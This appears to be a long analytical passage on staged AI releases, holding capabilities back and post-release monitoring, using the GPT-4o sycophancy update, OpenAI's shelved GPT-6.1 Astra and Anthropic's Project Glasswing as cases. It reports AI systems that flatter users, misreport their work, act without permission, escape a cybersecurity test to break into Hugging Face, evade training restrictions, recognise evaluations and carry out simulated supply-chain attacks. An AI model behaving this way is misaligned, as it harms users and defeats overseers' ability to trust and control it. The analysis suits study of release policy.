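Writing the rule down early matters because a team that has worked on a version for months will find it easy to explain away a bad number. It also makes the team decide how many false alarms to accept. If a developer checks a growing pile of data ten times, using the usual 5% threshold each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% even when the two versions are identical. That rate may be acceptable for a pause that the developer can lift the next day, but it is too high for concluding that the new version is better.

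### From GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made the term "staged release" familiar in 2019 with GPT-2, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. In February it announced a model with 1.5 billion parameters but published only a version about a twelfth of that size, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between releases, it looked for misuse and let outside researchers study the smaller versions.

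By November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have prevented some misuse, or the model may never have been very dangerous. The delay's effectiveness also depended on nobody else building the same thing, and in August two graduates of Brown University announced that they had made their own version of the full model.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages as open-weight models of different sizes, none of which it could recall. The developer of a hosted system can give the same model to more people at each stage and still withdraw it from all of them. Microsoft's waitlist for Bing was one such stage. GPT-6 Astra had two public stages in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got it first, and all paying ChatGPT users were to follow "over the coming days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026)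 adds that businesses got access first so that they could deal with security weaknesses, which is a different reason for staging a release than finding faults in the model.

### When a slow rollout reduces harm

Releasing a faulty version to 5% of users instead of all of them cuts part of the damage to a twentieth, but not the rest, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose U people use a system each day and a share s of them have the new version. The version then accumulates sU user-days every day, where a user-day is one person using the system on one day. If users report the fault at a rate of r per user-day, the developer receives rsU reports a day. If the developer notices the fault after k reports, noticing takes k/(rsU) days, and the exposure in that time is

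sU × k/(rsU) = k/r

The share cancels out. A smaller group meets the fault less often each day, but it takes proportionally longer to produce the reports. The share matters only afterwards, during the L days that the developer needs to correct the fault:

total exposure = k/r + sUL

Suppose a system has 100 million daily users, who file one report per 100,000 user-days, and the developer notices the problem after 200 reports and then takes two days to correct it.

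| Share with the new version | Days until noticed | Exposure before that (million user-days) | Exposure during correction (million user-days) | Total (million user-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 20 | 200 | 220 |
| 25% | 0.8 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| 5% | 4 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 1% | 20 | 20 | 2 | 22 |

Releasing a system to 5% of users instead of all of them avoids 190 million user-days of exposure and takes less than four extra days. Reducing the release further to 1% avoids only 8 million more and takes another 16 days. A slow rollout therefore helps most when correction is slow and the user base is large. If the developer could restore the old version within an hour, full release would result in about 24 million user-days of exposure and a 5% release about 20 million, so staging would help little.

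A stage that ends too early can fail to reduce exposure. Suppose the developer releases the version to 1% of users for a week. That produces 7 million user-days and about 70 reports, too few for the developer to notice the problem. If the developer then releases the version to everyone, the other 130 reports needed arrive within about three hours, but another 200 million user-days of exposure accumulate while the problem is corrected. The total is 220 million, the same as with no first stage. If the next step had been 10% of users instead, the total would have been 40 million.

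The developer could lower k and notice sooner, but people complain about every version. If even the old version draws a similar complaint once in 10,000 user-days, there would be about 200 such complaints after 2 million user-days, give or take 14, and 20 extra ones could easily be chance. After 20 million there would be about 2,000, give or take 45, and an extra 200 would stand out. Raising r works better. Automated monitors that catch ten times as many cases as users report, without adding false alarms, would cut the first term from 20 million user-days to 2 million.

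The formula assumes that people report a fault at the same rate however many of them it affects. In practice, a fault that affects everyone gets into the news, and people who read about it check their own conversations. Small stages don't get these extra reports. If the report rate at the 5% stage were half as high, the total would be 50 million user-days instead of 30 million, still far below 220 million.

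Staged release also assumes that harm grows in proportion to use, which isn't necessarily true when agents interact. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, says his group found that the number of interacting agents can change the outcome. A trial with 5% of users could go perfectly and still be a poor guide to what happens when most agents on the internet run the same model.

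### Harms that take weeks to appear

Slow harms, such as a growing reliance on a chatbot, produce no reports at first, however many people have the new version.

If the harm appears only after T days of use, and reports then come in at the same rate as before, the waiting time adds to the correction delay:

total exposure = k/r + sU(T + L)

With the earlier figures and a harm that takes 30 days to appear, full release results in 3.2 billion user-days of exposure and a 5% release results in 180 million. Staging helps even more than it does for fast harms, but the 5% stage has to last 34 days for the developer to notice the harm. If the developer sees no harm in the first week and releases the version to everyone, exposure reaches 2.9 billion user-days, and nearly all the benefit of staging is lost.

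The developer also has to keep the same people in the group. Choosing a new random 5% every morning works for finding faults that appear in a single reply, but hardly anyone would then use the new version for 30 days running. And the developer has to measure changes in people's lives over the month, such as in their sleep, spending or contact with friends.

Release schedules leave little room for long stages. GPT-6 Astra began rolling out on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days later, before a three-month stage would have ended. A developer can instead release widely but keep a small random group on the old version for several months as a comparison. This does not prevent early exposure, but it does make a slow harm visible. The comparison group goes without any real improvements in the meantime.

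### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-documented failure of staged release involved an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. The company gave a full account a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update made the model sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

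The problem began in training. After a model has learned to predict text, OpenAI has it write replies, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. One signal might score whether an answer is correct, and another whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's character. For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

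Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes press thumbs-up for replies that agree with them, which probably made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI also saw cases in which memory increased it, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. The company called all of this an early assessment.

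The update then went through the normal review. It generally did well on automated tests of ability and behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, so they were not designed to catch harm to well-meaning ones. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it.

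The exception was the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch. Some were concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while, but its launch process had no test for it. OpenAI chose the favourable figures over the testers' unease and later described this as "the wrong call".

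The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched the early signals for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (ChatGPT's equivalent of Bing's metaprompt), which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems.

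The exposure formula suggests that a slower release alone would have reduced total exposure by about half at best. OpenAI needed roughly two days at full release to notice the fault and roughly two more to finish correcting it. At a 5% share, with the same rate of complaints, noticing would have taken about forty days, and the exposure before that point would have been the same. Only the exposure during the correction would have shrunk. OpenAI had also tried the update on a small group beforehand, and the result had encouraged it to go ahead.

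OpenAI's A/B tests on a small group gave no warning of the fault because they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and a flattering model does well on all of these. OpenAI had also just trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, so the tests partly measured whether that training had worked. In the formula, r was close to zero or even negative, because people who encountered the fault were responding with approval. A longer or larger test with these measures would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

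A measure is useful only if the fault makes its score worse. For sycophancy, a tester could describe the same quarrel from each person's side and check whether the model agrees with whoever is speaking, or present an obviously bad business plan and count how often the model praises it. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results outweigh the testers' judgment. That seems right for this launch, but vague unease is a weak basis for stopping launches in general, and the testers would have had a stronger case with a measurement to support it.

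OpenAI promised to do several things differently:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the launch process, and improve its automated tests and A/B experiments.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing.
- In some cases it would add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a version early and comment on it.
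- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

The first promise addresses the failure most directly, though outsiders can hardly check whether OpenAI keeps it. The alpha phase might not have helped in April, since volunteer testers can enjoy flattery too. OpenAI also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", a sensible rule given that it had considered this update too subtle to announce.

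### GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later, on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before any public stage. It had planned to release the model in October and put it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. The model did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It would also go ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

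GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in another way, becoming less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up before a task is finished. In *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, Pearl (2026) recounts that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had to find the right line between staying within scope and pressing on when a task gets difficult. The case resembles that of GPT-4o, because an agent that finishes more jobs would probably have pleased users in an A/B test, as flattery did. But in 2026 OpenAI had tests for the accompanying fault and canceled the launch because of the results.

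A public stage would also have been a bad way to find this fault. A staged release depends on users reporting problems, and users can report an agent that deletes their files. But if the agent skips a step and claims to have completed it, they can't report the problem unless they check its work.

OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that autumn. Its agents had earlier escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September another agent got around restrictions meant to keep it off the internet during training, although Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that this was a different model.

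It is less clear who made the decision. Jain explained it in public, and press reports attribute it to the company without naming a person or committee. Outsiders also had little information with which to check the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford told the Science Media Centre that OpenAI had not publicly defined "scope and authorisation", and he called for independent oversight of such decisions. Baronchelli supported the decision but noted that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. OpenAI does publish system cards for models it releases. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

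Outside tests matter here because a company's own test can miss ways in which a model exceeds its authorised scope. In OpenAI's test, which gave models difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But according to Mint, the Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulations to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people then install.

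OpenAI said it would investigate the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Its system card, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the model is similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. This is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. The new model may well be much better than GPT-6.1 on this fault, but the card compares it with GPT-6. Without figures for the shelved model, outsiders cannot tell whether the model improved enough or OpenAI relaxed its standard. The card also reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises when it is being tested, which makes the similar scores less reassuring.

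### What staging costs

The simplest drawback of staging is delay, which can do harm. If a new version corrects a dangerous error in medical advice, releasing it to only 5% of users leaves the other 95% with the error. A developer should therefore stage changes whose effects are uncertain and release narrow, well-understood fixes quickly. OpenAI was right not to stage its emergency change to GPT-4o's instructions, since almost any delay would have been worse than a clumsy instruction.

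Staging also gives some people better tools than others. When a company picks a random share of users, luck decides who goes first, but companies often start with paying customers. A week after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI began giving subscribers and business customers a version of GPT-6.2 for ordinary chat. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, a Polish news report, says there was no date for users of the free plan or the cheap Go plan, whereas GPT-6 had gone to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users in October. The report also says the new version makes far fewer factual errors and is safer for younger users. If so, teenagers who cannot pay will have to wait longer for the safer version than those who can.

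Paying customers are also a poor sample of all users. Suppose a fault affects only teenagers, who account for 10% of all use but only 1% of use in the early group. The early group would then report the fault at a tenth of the rate of the whole population. With the figures above, the developer would need 200 million user-days to notice the fault instead of 20 million, and a stage with 5 million daily users would have to last forty days instead of four. Before widening a release, the developer should check that each vulnerable group has used the new version enough, and if not, extend the stage or recruit more people from that group.

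Competition makes it harder to release a system in stages. Four week-long stages would take up more than a third of the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and its successor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a "heated battle" for business customers between OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, and notes that GPT-6.2 Astra appeared days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that the model became available to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and to developers on the same day. OpenAI may have run longer stages internally, and none of this proves that competition shortened the public ones, but a company in its position would have felt pressure to release quickly.

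A developer that waits while its competitors don't puts itself at a disadvantage. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for slower AI development, but Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that such talk from companies had brought limited change, and that governments should set enforceable rules. A minimum length for public stages would be a fairly good rule of this kind, because it would apply equally to every competitor and anyone could check compliance from the dates on which each group of users got access.

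## Holding a capability back to give society time

A staged release helps a developer find faults in a system, but developers sometimes hold back a system that works as intended because other people need time to prepare for what it can do. For example, a model that finds security flaws in software helps attackers as well as the people who maintain that software, and more testing will not change this. The delay is useful only if the maintainers use it to fix flaws, so its success depends largely on people the developer does not control.

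### Adaptation buffers

The policy researcher Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the gap between the most capable models and those anyone can get. While this gap lasts, society knows roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen its defences.

Toner notes that training the best model gets more expensive over time, while reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A government that wants to limit the best models can therefore concentrate on a few very large computing clusters. But if it wants to stop novices from getting help with hacking a power grid, it has to watch more and more people as the cost falls. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to scrutinise anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces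 of uranium.

Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. She is open to all three measures but doubts that they can work indefinitely. She thinks developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying the date when a capability becomes widely available, or researchers can forecast that date more clearly so that preparation starts earlier. In her view, trials of how much AI models help people make biological weapons had given governments enough warning by 2025 to begin preparing.

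A delay succeeds if it gives defenders enough time before an equivalent system is freely available, and if they use that time. For software, they need time to find the flaws, write the fixes and get them installed. In a hypothetical example, finding and reporting a set of flaws takes 60 days and writing the fixes takes 14. After that, half of the computers still at risk install the fixes every 30 days. If attackers get an equivalent model after 140 days, about 22% of the computers will still be at risk. If they get it after 280 days, less than 1% will be. With the original 140 days, finding and reporting the flaws in 30 days instead of 60 would leave about 11% at risk, so defenders can gain a lot by working faster even without a longer delay.

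There is little good data on how quickly users install fixes. Mozilla writes in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that it normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix because some users are slow to update. Propelex, which sells security services, says in a marketing post that companies leave 45% of vulnerabilities unpatched after 12 months, but such a post is weak evidence for an exact figure.

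The installation period has also become more dangerous. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, but working out an attack from it used to require expertise that few people had. When Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security fixes, the model built working attacks from 8 of them without human help. Publishing a fix protects the people who install it but increases the risk to those who haven't yet.

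Toner acknowledges that buffers may be too short. Several threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse by people and is less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

### How far open-weight models lag

The extra time usually ends when an open-weight model catches up, since anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave models 70 short tasks and some longer simulated attacks, including one on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model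 that was four months older, and on the corporate network it matched one that was almost seven months older.

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks the same gap in *Open-weight models*, using indexes that combine many tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published separate assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The lags for GLM-5.2 in CAISI's rows below come from comparing release dates.

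| Source and date | Open-weight model | Abilities compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best models since January | Overall | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
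| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI's 2026 range is lower than the 6 to 10 months it measured for models released between January and September 2025, which suggests that it is, but Epoch AI's figure for the newer GLM-5.3 is towards the upper end of the 2026 range. Public tests may also understate the gap, by almost a factor of two according to the analysis *how far behind are open models*, which compares them with private tests. Defenders should still plan for the short end of the range, because being ready two months early does much less harm than being two months late.

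An average lag is also a poor predictor after a sudden jump in ability. AISI warned that its results did not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back in April 2026.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release the model generally, because attackers could use it to exploit software on a large scale. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could search their own software for flaws first. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among the first partners.

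About 50 organisations had access for the first eight weeks. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 more, in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Later that month it introduced a successor, Mythos 5, which Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, describe as a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5. A US government order temporarily suspended access to both models.

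In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme and created three levels of access (Help Net Security, *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, 2026). The lowest is for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software, and is open to many security teams and open-source maintainers. The second adds authorised simulated attacks. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests critical systems such as power grids and flight software. Existing Glasswing members went straight to the third level.

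The partners found flaws quickly. In a May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said they had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. By October Anthropic was reporting at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities in partners' systems, found between April and July, and another 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, an Italian news report, says that the partner figure came from only 33 organisations and that developers had released more than 9,300 patches, enough to fix about 7% of the flaws if each patch fixed one.

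Repairs were slowest in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic noted that the usual 90-day period before a flaw becomes public was still in its early stages and that it had probably missed some fixes. It also said that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model on general sale. They were faster largely because they were fixing their own code. The main constraint was evidently a shortage of people who could make repairs, which access to the strongest model did little to relieve.

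Outside counts are less favorable. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck reported on 9 November that Anthropic's public ledger contained 37,966 findings, 217 of them labeled "fixed". Since September the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and just 15 fixes. The comparison is harsh if Anthropic has not yet checked or passed on many of the findings. Three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and 629 confirmed patches. Three weeks of progress at the earlier rate would not explain the difference, so the two sources probably count differently. Even by EconoTimes' figures, only about 12% of the flaws had a confirmed patch after almost eight months.

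It is also unclear how much the restricted model contributed. AISI tested it independently and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, called it a step up over earlier models. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend at building attacks from known flaws, but that its advantage in finding flaws was less certain. In May, 21 large organisations published 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on them.

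The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked library for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. If older models can find most flaws, defenders without special access could have started looking for them earlier, but so could attackers.

### When the buffer ended

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026), the company gave selected security partners access and said it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks. noze's *GLM-5.3* records that Z.ai published them on 25 August, three days before its deadline. That was 140 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If GLM-5.3 counts as an equivalent, it came more than three months before early December, the lower end of the estimate Anthropic made on 2 June.

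Whether GLM-5.3 is equivalent to Mythos Preview depends on the task. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested both models on building attacks against part of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning people about a free competitor. Epoch AI's index, which covers many more tests, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared. Z.ai's own figures also put GLM-5.3 well behind Mythos 5 at turning flaws into attacks. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on the same kind of test.

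A weaker model may still be good enough to attack a particular program, so full equivalence is too lenient a test for a defender. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. The model succeeded on all six Firefox releases it tried, at roughly $1,000 each. The Russian news report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) adds that each attack also used an undisclosed flaw, which Mozilla fixed after Epoch AI reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed even though the researchers spent about $100,000.

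Mozilla had been one of the most diligent users of the head start. In *The zero-days are numbered*, it had written that defenders finally had a chance to win "decisively". Removing 271 flaws surely made Firefox harder to attack, but the attacks showed that 140 days were not enough for a well-staffed organisation to find every flaw. They also showed that Mozilla needed to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

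### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI has restricted its models' hacking abilities in much the same way. In December 2025, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that OpenAI was preparing a "trusted access" programme for defenders. Its models' scores on hacking challenges had just risen from 27% to 76% in three months. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that by the time GLM-5.3 came out, both OpenAI and Anthropic required organisations to register to use their best models for exploiting flaws.

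OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions and gave businesses a head start of only a few days, which is too short to repair much software. The protection therefore has to come from keeping the riskiest functions from ordinary users, and it lasts only as long as the limits work and no free model offers the same functions. Anthropic kept the whole Mythos Preview model from the public. This deprived ordinary users of more, but it did not depend on safeguards that, by Anthropic's own account, no company had yet made strong enough.

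### The case for early and repeated release

OpenAI has long argued that society adapts better to AI that arrives in small steps. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it wrote that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks themselves, adjust the economy and introduce regulation. It called for short cycles of releasing, learning and correcting, an approach known as iterative deployment.

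One reason to think staged release works is that people often learn about a technology only by using it. Teachers could not have designed sensible homework rules for chatbots from a technical description, and Microsoft did not foresee two-hour conversations with a search engine. Several small shocks may also do less harm than one large one. Suppose emergency teams can handle 150 serious incidents a month. If four releases each cause 120 incidents in different months, the teams can handle them all, but if a single release causes all 480 in one month, 330 go unattended.

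The second argument works only if society has time to recover between releases. If the four releases come within the same month, the teams face the same 480 incidents. The 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and its successor, for example, left little time to pass a law. Frequent releases can bring changes too quickly for anyone to learn from them.

The people who bear the risk may also never have agreed to it. Someone who signs up to test a new chatbot has made some kind of choice, but a patient whose hospital shuts down after a cyberattack has not, even if the whole industry learns something useful from the attack. Every new technology exposes bystanders to risk, as developers sometimes point out, but societies usually respond with safety rules and compensation instead of treating the exposure as a form of education.

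Early release is therefore easiest to defend when people can learn from small, reversible mistakes. It is much harder to defend for a capability that lets a few people harm many, because attackers learn from the release too. Anthropic's restricted release also expanded in steps, from 50 organisations to 200 and then to a wider programme, but it began with the people best placed to make repairs. The 2024 paper *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* takes a similar middle position, presenting adaptation as a crucial complement to limits on what AI systems can do.

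### Is adoption slow enough?

Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who criticised the Bing launch, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor are less worried about the speed of change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the effects of AI depend on how fast people put it to use, and that this happens much more slowly than models improve. An organisation has to find a use for the technology, train its staff, change its procedures and satisfy its regulators. Electricity took decades to raise factory productivity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and think these will give institutions time to adjust.

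Their argument is easier to assess if we separate access, use and dependence. Access is no longer slow. OpenAI could give GPT-6 to all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users in October 2026, while factory owners never got electricity that quickly. But use can lag far behind access. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults said they used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures have very probably risen in the more than two years since, but they show how the number of users can exaggerate the change in people's work.

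Deep dependence, where an organisation could no longer manage without the system, usually takes even longer to develop. A hospital may try an AI system for notes in a week but take years to reorganise its staff around it. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strong for harms that come from dependence, and institutions have some time. But individuals can become dependent much faster, because a lonely person can start talking to a chatbot every night without anyone having to approve a purchase or rewrite a procedure.

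Slow adoption is also little reassurance against misuse. A criminal group can start using a new model the day it comes out, while the company it attacks needs approval, testing and a maintenance window to install a fix. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe then mainly slow down defenders. In Glasswing, for example, the AI found flaws in weeks, but the repairs had to wait for people. In *a year to fix security*, a developer who writes as jyn similarly argues that frontier models can find and fix flaws quickly, and that the remaining difficulty is deploying the fixes.

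Strict controls would not necessarily work better. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which grew out of the same project, accepts that misuse is a real risk but emphasises that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has required measures including decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those efforts could also target a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, and a file of model weights has no equivalent. Toner would agree. The important disagreement is about how urgently to use the time before a capability spreads, and the evidence from 2026 favours Toner's call for large and immediate preparation.

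### What waiting costs

Delaying the release of a capability keeps its benefits from some people. One bank in Glasswing used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, but banks outside the project could not use the model this way. Safeguards on public models can also block legitimate work. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated cyber operations, five times each. The safeguards blocked all 50 attempts by a user without special permission and 46 of 50 at the defensive permission level. At the second permission level, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The test consists largely of attacks, so the blocks were mostly working as intended, but a security team that needs to simulate an attack cannot use the model to do so without the right approval.

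Holding a model back also gives the developer power to choose who gets protected first. Glasswing began with some of the richest technology companies. This was efficient because billions of people use their software, but those companies were also best able to protect themselves. Independent researchers cannot apply for the second level of the new programme. Anthropic reviews applicants for the highest level together with the US government, so a foreign electricity company may depend on that government's goodwill to test its own grid with the best tools. A fairer programme would reserve places and paid help for small maintainers, who are least able to make repairs.

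Outsiders have less chance to check a developer's claims about a restricted model. Much of the early argument about whether Mythos Preview was better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 arose because some evaluators had tested an earlier, weaker version. The figure of 129,000 flaws comes from a survey of Glasswing partners. Giving independent testers such as AISI access reduces this problem, particularly if they can publish unfavourable results.

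Finally, competitors may not wait. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for only 11 days, less than the two weeks it takes on average to patch one serious flaw. Anthropic's restrictions could not prevent that release, but they probably gave defenders an extra 140 days. Once an equivalent model is freely available, the restrictions mostly hinder defenders, so it is better to widen their access, as Anthropic did in October.

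### Slowing the frontier

In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower AI development, which differs from holding back a finished model. Slower development delays the next capability, but it gives society little extra time to prepare for one that already exists, because companies such as Z.ai can keep catching up while the leading companies pause.

Suppose Anthropic had stopped developing new models for six months after Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 would probably still have arrived in August, unless Z.ai had relied on what its rivals were doing, and defenders would still have had about 140 days to prepare for it. But Mythos 5 would have appeared around December instead of June, so defenders would have had one set of new abilities to deal with instead of two. That would have helped with the situation Toner fears most, in which several threats arrive before society has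 adapted to any of them.

Some respondents doubted that companies would restrain themselves. Denis Newman-Griffis's call for enforceable rules is hard to dismiss, because a company that pauses gives its competitors a chance to overtake it. By Toner's reasoning, a limit on frontier models would at least be easier to enforce than a permanent ban on a particular ability, because only a few organisations have the computing clusters to train them. However, the limit would have to cover Chinese developers, or the gap between the leaders and the open models would shrink while the leaders waited.

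## Watching a system in use

After a release, the developer can study real conversations instead of guessing what people will ask. But there are far too many conversations to read, and some harm happens outside them. Post-release monitoring, which means collecting and analysing evidence about a system's behaviour and effects in use, therefore combines several tools, from automatic filters to public databases.

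### The layers of monitoring

Automated checks screen each message and reply while the user waits, using classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that ChatGPT blocks replies that its classifiers flag as breaking its safety training, with stronger protections for minors and people who are not logged in. No other layer covers every response or can stop a reply before anyone reads it. But these checks have to be fast and use little computing power, and OpenAI admitted that some content got through because a classifier had underestimated its severity.

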